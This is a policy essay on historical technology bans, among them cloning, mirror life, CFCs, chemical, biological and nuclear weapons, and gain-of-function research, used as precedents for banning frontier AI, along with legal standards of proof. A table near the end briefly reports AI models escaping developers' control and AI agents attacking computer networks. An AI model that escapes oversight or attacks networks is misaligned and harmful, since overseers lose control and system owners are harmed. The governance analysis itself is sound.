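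The US Congress never passed a federal ban on human cloning, because legislators who all opposed cloning babies disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The same dispute blocked a proposed United Nations treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning. UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008) gives the vote as 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstaining and 36 absent, so fewer than half of the members supported it. A narrower declaration against cloning babies would probably have won more support.

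Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, but the bans may not be the main reason. Cloning primates was very hard, and Chinese scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep until 2018. Few people wanted a clone, and most couples who could not conceive had other treatments.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and nearly all organisms use the same form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that attack bacteria probably could not infect it. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains that mirror life cannot evolve from existing life, so the danger will arise only if somebody builds it.

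Scientists published a warning about mirror cells in 1992, but for decades after, funders treated building one as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That year, a grant-maker's question about the risk led the biologist Kevin Esvelt to investigate it (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

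In December 2024, 38 biologists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). A 299-page technical study accompanied the warning (Zimmer, 2024). Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had once worked towards a mirror cell herself (Scientific American, *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

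The response was fast but voluntary. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) reports that several American funders refused to fund such research and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life without convincing evidence of safety, and some of them argued in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear red lines well before a mirror organism becomes feasible. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which includes several scientists from Chinese institutions, is preparing recommendations for governments.

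Two years after the warning, promises by scientists and funders are still the main restraint on mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues were still urging the United States to start work on legislation and treaties. They argue that a government cannot wait and adapt, because there are few reliable early signs and it might already be too late to contain the organism once the first experiment succeeds. They also want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. The United States would give up little by making that promise if a mirror organism would be as dangerous to its maker as to anyone else.

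*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away, so there is still time to act. This makes voluntary restraint easier today, but it also means that restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

#### Where to draw the line

Most experts accept work on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may lead to longer-lasting drugs. An expert roundtable reported on by the UK government recommended clearly distinguishing these molecules from anything that can replicate itself, because banning both could end useful medical research.

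The steps in between are harder to classify. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he could accept a mirror ribosome used outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living organism. That condition would be hard to enforce once the method was public.

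In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John Evans and four colleagues propose reviews at set decision points instead of a ban. A RAND scientist replied in the same publication, in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, that decision points stop only people who follow the rules. Legitimate laboratories could do most of the difficult work and leave a short last step for somebody else. The scientist therefore wants work to stop far enough short of mirror bacteria that nobody could finish it alone, even if that means giving up some useful research. This is persuasive if mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the 2024 group fears, but if the group is wrong, it would give up useful research unnecessarily.

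Researchers could reduce the chance of error by gathering better evidence, without building a mirror organism. Early simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Fady wants laboratories to test this with harmless mirror molecules. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports progress on ways to detect mirror life. Detection would help inspectors but could not undo a release.

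### What made early action possible

| | Recombinant DNA | Blinding lasers | Human cloning | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Few laboratories | A few armies and arms companies | Few specialists | No one yet |
| Value given up | Small at first, then very large | Small | Small | Small, if mirror molecules stay legal |
| Line | Graded by risk | Purpose of the weapon | Placing the embryo in a woman | Self-replication, with disputed steps before it |
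| Substitute | Safer versions of the experiment | Other weapons and lasers | Fertility treatment | Mirror molecules made without cells |
| Moral revulsion | Weak | Strong | Strong | Mostly fear of the consequences |

Moral revulsion helped people restrict blinding lasers and human cloning, but biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments without much of it. A clear line was useful but not essential, since the rules on recombinant DNA were complicated and changed often. How much value people gave up by accepting a restriction seems to matter most. They have kept the restrictions on blinding lasers and cloned babies for decades, but loosened those on recombinant DNA within a few years as the technique became more useful and the evidence of danger weakened. Because both changes happened together, this case cannot show whether scientists would have kept the rules if the technique had been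 both profitable and dangerous.

In two of the cases, the people who would have done the work also gave the warning. They knew which experiments to stop, and their colleagues could not easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to science. It also helped that funders could enforce restraint by withholding grants, although this would not stop a rich company or a state with its own laboratories.

### The cases nobody recorded

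Four successes are weak evidence of how often restraint works, because people choose such cases knowing how they ended. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has tried to assemble a broader record. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas later put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and said many needed much more research.

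He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because cancelled weapons leave far fewer records than weapons that armies used. A cancelled weapon may leave only a few pages in an archive, and some proposals leave nothing. Historians may also assume that a cancelled project could never have worked, although the people who cancelled it might have had other reasons.

It is just as easy to overstate the role of fear in the abandonment of a technology, when it may have made little difference. Cost and technical problems counted heavily against nuclear-powered aircraft, and a ten-gigaton bomb may have had no military use. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He accepts that the reasons for restraint are often hard to separate, and he does not conclude that restraint would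 be easy or wise for AI. AI lacks several features that helped in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products.

Even a perfect list of abandoned technologies would not give a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Suppose 40 of Maas's 160 candidates turned out to be technologies that were deliberately held back because they were dangerous. The success rate would be 50% if people had seriously tried to stop 80 technologies, but only 5% if they had tried to stop 800.

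Successful restraint also prevents people from learning whether it was necessary. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will observe what it would have done. People know that the fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated only because the NIH later let the experiments go ahead.

Historians could get a fairer estimate by starting with the warnings instead of the outcomes. They could list every technology that a scientific academy or defence ministry called both feasible and dangerous in, say, 1960, and trace what happened to each. The list would include the failures, though it would still miss dangers that nobody wrote down.

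## Technologies prohibited after they existed or did harm

More often, governments have banned a technology only after companies had sold it or armies had killed with it. By then the danger is easier to prove, but more people would lose from a ban, and some of the damage may be permanent.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Companies began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s and later in foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would rise into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but Molina and Rowland warned that a 10% loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott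 of aerosol sprays.

Manufacturers rejected the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol* records that the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed it in 1976, and that the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFC aerosols as early as 1978. These bans cost little, because other gases and pump sprays did the same job. They did not cover refrigerators, foams or cleaning fluids, and by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was rising again.

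In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while many scientific uncertainties remained, as The Conversation's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story* points out. The aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to CFCs came out two weeks later. At first the treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened it into a nearly complete ban, which took effect in those countries in 1996.

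Governments could act within two years of the discovery of the ozone hole partly because they had already worked on ozone depletion for a decade. The Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* dates the first UN action plan to 1977.

Financial incentives also built support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs. DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs and at first resisted controls. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, the company came to support the treaty partly because it could export substitutes, which the 1978 aerosol ban had encouraged companies to develop. Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members help pay for poorer ones to switch. UNEP reports that every nation has ratified it.

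Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

The Montreal Protocol came too late to prevent the ozone hole but early enough to reverse most of the damage. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066, almost 80 years after the treaty. Late action could work because the harm built up slowly and the atmosphere repairs itself once emissions stop.

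### Chemical weapons

In 1899, before any army had used gas on a large scale, governments tried to ban gas warfare by promising not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, and defenders of the attack argued that the promise covered only shells. Gas had killed about 90,000 people by the end of the First World War.

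The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans making and keeping the weapons, followed only in 1993. Under the convention, inspectors visit declared factories, and a member can demand an inspection of any suspicious site, although no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

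The Chemical Weapons Convention came too late for people already harmed by chemical weapons, but it did get rid of existing weapons. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. The worst failure is Syria, which joined in 2013, gave up the stock it had declared, and used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why rivals fail to cooperate, points out that armies lost little by giving up chemical weapons, which are unreliable and hard to control. Conventional weapons can serve most of the same purposes. The paper also attributes the armies' restraint to a strong taboo against chemical weapons.

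### Biological weapons

German agents infected the Allies' horses and mules during the First World War, and Japan spread plague in China from 1940. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It is one of the closest precedents for a ban on building dangerous AI because it covers development, but it does not provide for inspections.

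The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of the treaty's first 20 years. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme behind a civilian front. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it only in 1992.

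Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' secrets.

The Biological Weapons Convention was in time in the sense that it preceded any large biological war between major powers. However, most states had little use for the weapons, and the treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, the one superpower that wanted them. Governments can still destroy their stocks after a late ban, but this would not remove a contagious germ that had already spread.

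### Nuclear weapons

By 1939, physicists knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, and Leo Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. One found that Szilárd had at best limited success. Another describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project, and argues that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it solved its safety problems.

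The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. The next year it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further.

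The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promised never to build any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors did not discover a secret Iraqi programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

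The treaty still did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. States started or considered 31 to 38 weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The treaty was only part of the reason, because American promises to defend allies also helped.

States restricted nuclear weapons only after some had built them, but warheads can be dismantled. South Africa gave up its six, and the world total has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. A state that disarms still knows how to build the weapons, but to rebuild them it needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are slow and expensive to make.

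Supporters of an AI ban find this record encouraging. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that 80 years without superintelligence might be enough, and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement by force. But the nuclear treaty counts as a success because there has been no nuclear war, even though nine states have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think that one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, and by that standard the treaty would have failed several times.

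### Research on enhanced viruses

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus did not pass between humans, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and that the pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, an advisory board that had first wanted the journals to leave out sensitive details recommended full publication instead.

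The government's own pause, on funding for certain experiments that enhance dangerous germs, came after a series of accidents in 2014. Federal laboratories sent out live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, as Epstein notes, but they led the government to reassess that funding, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

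From 17 October 2014, U.S. federal agencies stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. government (2014) exempted research urgently needed for public health or national security. It also exempted the testing of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. But GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that one researcher was ordered to stop projects that included tracking flu viruses already in circulation.

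The US government aimed to end its pause on funding gain-of-function research in under a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months. It was to end when the government adopted a new policy, whether or not anyone had shown that the research was safe. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced case-by-case reviews and allowed funding to resume the same day. One rule required researchers to show that no safer method would answer their question. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that some researchers could always meet this rule, because only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended. The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar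 weakness, because its pause on AI would end once a new department had staff and rules.

The U.S. government's stricter *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for experiments likely to have any of seven dangerous results, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. It also covers the creation of mirror organisms. Private research remains legal, but institutions that receive federal money must report it. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

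Nobody knows whether these restrictions came in time, partly because scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. A funding ban could not reverse a pandemic that an enhanced virus had already started.

### The gap between evidence and prohibition

| Technology | First evidence | Decisive evidence | Prohibition | Years after decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974, theory | 1985, ozone hole | 1987 | 2 |
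| Chemical weapons | 1915, first mass attack | 1915 | 1925 (use), 1993 (possession) | 10 and 78 |
| Biological weapons | First World War, sabotage | 1940, attacks in China | 1925 (use), 1972 (possession) | 32 for possession |
| Nuclear weapons | 1939, physics | 1945, Hiroshima | 1968 (spread) | 23 |
| Enhanced viruses | 2011, ferret experiments | None | 2014 (pause), 2026 (federal funding) | – |

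The dates are partly a matter of judgement, especially those for "decisive", but the three weapons treaties that cover possession came decades after the evidence was available. The ozone treaty was by far the fastest, at two years. That would still be slow for AI, because models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years at METR's estimated rate.

The virus pause is the only case in which a government restricted a technology within months of the event that prompted the restriction. The pause needed no treaty or new law because the government funded the research.

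### AI beside the five cases

| Feature | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Enhanced viruses | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value given up | Moderate, with substitutes | Low | Low | Low, since nuclear power stays legal | Low, some medical value | Very high |
| Number of makers | Few large companies | Many states could | Many laboratories could | Nine states | Few laboratories | Few at the frontier, many behind it |
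| Visibility of production | High | Medium | Low | High | Low, except to funders | High for large training runs, low for use |
| Ease of copying | Low, needs a factory | Medium | High, germs multiply | Low, needs rare material | High once methods are public | Very high for weights, low for chips |
| Military advantage | None | Limited | Limited | Very high | Limited | Very high |
| Clarity of the line | High, named chemicals | Medium, purpose and lists | Low, purpose | High | Low | Low |
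| Can late action reverse the harm? | Mostly, over decades | Stocks yes, deaths no | Stocks yes, an epidemic no | Warheads yes, a war no | Not after a pandemic | Probably not after weights spread |

Only nuclear weapons match AI's very high military advantage, and none of the five technologies had economic value comparable to AI's. A state can give up nerve gas and keep its chemical industry, but according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, it cannot separate military from civilian AI in this way, because the same models and chips serve both purposes. The paper adds that building AI brings prestige, whereas chemical and biological weapons carry a stigma. Governments could also learn from the wartime use of chemical and nuclear weapons, but they would have to control the most dangerous AI before anyone deployed it.

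On this basis, the paper rates AI as harder to control than any other problem it considers. Its "Tragedy Index" grades five obstacles to cooperation from 1 to 4 and raises ten to the power of the average grade. AI averages 3.6 and scores 3,981, while nuclear rivalry averages 3 and scores 1,000. The fourfold gap exaggerates a modest difference in the author's own grades. If each grade counted twice as much as the one below it, instead of ten times as much, AI would score only about 1.5 times as high as nuclear rivalry.

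The difference in economic value between CFCs and AI is easier to measure. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the CFC market, worth roughly $10 billion at the time of the treaty, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. Because the CFC figure is one year's sales, a fairer comparison is with Nvidia's yearly sales, which were about $130 billion before the talk. That is still 13 times as large, before allowing for inflation. There is also no substitute for advanced AI in sight.

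### Why AI might be easier to ban

Scher replies that AI depends on chips that are unusually easy to trace. He estimates that about three factories in the world make the main component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. Nuclear inspectors lack this advantage because many countries mine uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) regards the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because both combine legal duties with inspections. Scher admits that finding small data centres would be much harder.

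The reply is strong until somebody builds a dangerous model, because building one takes a scarce physical input, as building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium. After that, anyone with a copy of the model can secretly make more, as anyone with a sample of a germ can grow more.

Scher also argues that superintelligence gives no military advantage if it kills its maker. Leaders who believed this would want to stop developing it if they could be sure others had stopped too, and inspections could give them that assurance. But a leader who expects to control the technology has a reason to cheat.

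### Lessons that rest on one case

The five cases give fairly broad support to three conclusions. Governments usually wait for harm before acting, even when experts have warned them. They give up a technology more readily when substitutes exist or the technology is of little use to them, as with CFCs, nerve gas and germ weapons. A determined state can break a treaty even when inspectors are at work, as Syria, Iraq and North Korea did.

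Inspections still seem to help, since the Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme while party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, because biological weapons are also the hardest of the three types of weapon to inspect, so the treaty might have failed even with inspectors.

Among these five cases, only CFCs show that governments can act on a theory before anyone observes the harm, that a leading manufacturer may come to support a ban, and that late action can undo most of the environmental damage. But CFCs had nearly every favourable feature in the comparison. They had substitutes and no military use, and measurements of the air reveal who is cheating. Someone who cites the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as a model for AI needs to explain what would replace these advantages.

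Past cases are even less useful as a guide to ending an AI ban. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and finds none that set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The conditions that Scher and colleagues propose, such as expert agreement that alignment methods work, therefore have no close precedent in these treaties. The American virus pause did have an end condition, but the pause was a single government's funding decision and needed only a new policy to end.

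Finke recommends a prohibition for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause with three months' notice. Such clauses make it easier for cautious governments to sign, but North Korea used the one in the nuclear treaty to leave and build nuclear weapons.

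## What makes a prohibition legitimate

A ban on frontier AI would stop lawful work before anyone had proved the worst feared harms. People who lost a job, an investment or a possible cure could fairly ask whether the evidence was sufficient, whether a milder rule would have been enough, and who had the right to decide.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments may act before scientists are certain. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage.

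Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing, but the principle does not oblige a state to ban anything. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle. It reported that most experts think the principle does not in itself call for bans or for a reversed burden of proof.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives officials more practical guidance. They first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, politicians decide whether society should accept it. Any measure they take should:

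- be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen;
- treat comparable cases alike;
- be consistent with measures in similar areas where the evidence is complete;
- follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
- be open to review as new evidence arrives;
- be capable of making somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. But officials should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well, and they should not aim at zero risk. They should also listen to a credible scientific minority. The Commission warns that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the risk, although it makes an underestimate less likely.

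These criteria were written for health and the environment, but they fit the AI debate well. Supporters of a ban and those who would block individual models disagree about proportionality, since a ban is proportionate only if tests and safeguards cannot protect people equally well. Equal treatment is a problem for any ban that exempts the military, because a model that escapes from a defence laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Consistency favours strict rules, since the US federal government already refuses to fund some dangerous research on germs.

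### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has turned precaution into a legal test. Under its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, rules on food safety and on animal and plant health need sufficient scientific evidence, with one exception. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure if it meets four conditions, which the European Commission sets out from a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body:

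1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The state bases the measure on the information it has.
3. The state tries to get the information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time, which depends partly on how hard that information is to get.

Prevost (2005) argues that WTO rulings have confined precaution under the SPS Agreement almost entirely to Article 5.7. In one of these rulings, on Japanese restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that uncertainty alone does not meet the article's first condition, which is that the scientific evidence is insufficient. A state cannot use Article 5.7 just because experts disagree about a risk they have studied thoroughly.

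The agreement does not cover AI, but its conditions are a useful check on the proposals. Evidence about superintelligence is insufficient because none exists yet to study. The October 2025 statement ties the end of its prohibition partly to scientific consensus, which suits a provisional measure, but it does not commit anyone to doing the research. The Sanders–Casar bill fits less well because neither its permanent ban nor the end of its pause depends on what scientists learn.

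### Two American standards of proof

American judges have had to decide how much evidence an agency needs before it acts. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, voted 5–4 to uphold limits on lead in petrol. The law let the agency control additives that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers wanted it to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. That would have been very difficult, because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and nobody could isolate the effect of exhaust fumes.

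The court ruled for the EPA, reasoning that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. A small chance of great harm can therefore justify action, as can a large chance of a smaller harm. An agency may rely on suspected relationships and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

The judges drew on an earlier case about asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior, in which another court had accepted an unproved medical theory that swallowing the waste could cause cancer. Because that risk was somewhat remote, that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop. The EPA also acted gradually, cutting lead over five years. To prohibit lead outright, the agency would have had to find that its replacement would not be as dangerous. Under a similar requirement for AI, a government would have to consider whether a ban would move development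 to less careful companies or countries.

In 1980, the US Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in air from 10 parts per million to 1, on the presumption that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. Only three of the nine justices signed the passage on the burden of proof, but OSHA has used the significant-risk test ever since.

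The agency has to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, which it can do even if harm itself is unlikely. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. He also let agencies make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. Industry witnesses had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one worker in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA might have been able to defend its limit even with an estimate like that, but it had not made the required finding of significant risk.

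The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration later made the finding of significant risk that the Supreme Court had required, and in 1987 it adopted the same benzene limit of 1 part per million, nine years after its first attempt. The stricter standard of proof meant workers could be exposed to benzene above that limit for nine more years. A similar delay in banning dangerous AI could outlast the government's ability to enforce the ban.

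### How the evidence on AI would fare

No American law currently lets an agency ban frontier models under either standard, so the ratings below are only estimates of what a court might accept.

| Danger | Evidence by December 2026 | *Ethyl* standard | Benzene standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network in 12 of 12 runs; agents attacked Hugging Face | Met | Probably met |
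| Escape from developers' control | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Met | Probably met, for limited harm |
| Runaway AI research | Faster progress at Anthropic; the harm is theoretical | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Human extinction | Theory and expert opinion, with observed support for some premises | Arguable | Probably not met |

The measure must also fit the danger. Evidence about hacking could justify security rules or a block on a particular model, but it would not by itself justify a worldwide halt. Supporters of a halt need the kinds of evidence described in the last two rows of the table.

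The *Ethyl* standard seems to favour them, perhaps too much, because extinction is the most severe harm possible. A 10% chance of killing a million people carries the same expected loss as a 1-in-80,000 chance of killing all eight billion. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a new technology, so if severity alone were enough, almost any frightening story would justify a ban. The test is therefore whether the reasoning is better than a wild guess. The escapes and the hacking results support two of its premises, but judges could reasonably disagree about the inference from those premises to extinction.

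Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is almost four times Stevens's one in a thousand, but it is a personal judgement, and his benzene standard required substantial evidence. Congress could set a lower standard in a new law. Stevens was interpreting one statute, and he noted that Congress had sometimes required industry to prove that a substance was safe.

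### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong form of precaution, under which governments must avoid anything that might cause serious harm. He argued that this rule would often forbid the precaution too, since precautions can also cause serious harm. Slow drug approval protects some patients but leaves others untreated, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The rule seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A ban on AI could likewise delay cures, drive research into secret programmes or start a war over enforcement.

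The usual reply is to keep the principle for harms that are catastrophic and irreversible, and Sunstein himself accepts a version of this. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The feared outcome must be realistic, and three conditions must hold:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
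- People care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that people cannot accept.

Sceptics of AI risk estimates largely grant the first condition, that the probabilities are unknown, when they argue that nobody can calculate the risk. Bostrom's argument denies the second, that there is little to gain from taking the risk, since a successful superintelligence might give people more than a thousand extra years of life. The third condition, that the safe option has no catastrophic worst case, is also in doubt if enforcing a ban could lead to war between nuclear powers. The narrower principle answers Sunstein's objection when a ban's costs are ordinary ones, such as lost growth. It does not answer him when both choices risk catastrophe, because a government then has to compare how likely each catastrophe is.

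### Who may decide

The European Commission calls deciding what level of risk is acceptable "eminently political", which suggests that a legislature should decide. Legislators answer to voters and can weigh safety against other goals, but they act slowly and few of them understand how AI systems are tested.

An agency could act faster than Congress, but it needs clear authority. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens warned that an unlimited power to regulate any risk, however small, might be an unconstitutional "sweeping delegation of legislative power". He also pointed out that Congress had refused to let the labour secretary, acting alone, shut down factories even in imminent danger. The Supreme Court has since become stricter. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and in *Loper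 Bright* (2024) it told judges to interpret statutes themselves without deferring to agencies. An American agency could therefore hardly ban frontier AI under an old, general law.

Experts can advise on where to draw the line, as they did for fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain. The Warnock committee, which was chaired by a philosopher and included people who were not scientists, reported in 1984. It proposed a ban on keeping human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit that researchers did not come close to until 2016. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had been born in 1978, so a speaker in a House of Lords debate was not quite right to praise the committee for setting a standard on IVF long before science made it possible (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Parliament made the 14-day rule law in 1990, giving it democratic approval as well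 as expert backing, and set up an agency to license the work.

A dangerous model built in one country could harm people everywhere, and only a treaty gives other countries a say in prohibiting it. But voters have little direct influence over a treaty body, and MIRI's proposed council would start with just the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. If its members cannot agree unanimously, a qualified two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly let a technical body adjust compute limits but require national parliaments to approve any extension to new kinds of research.

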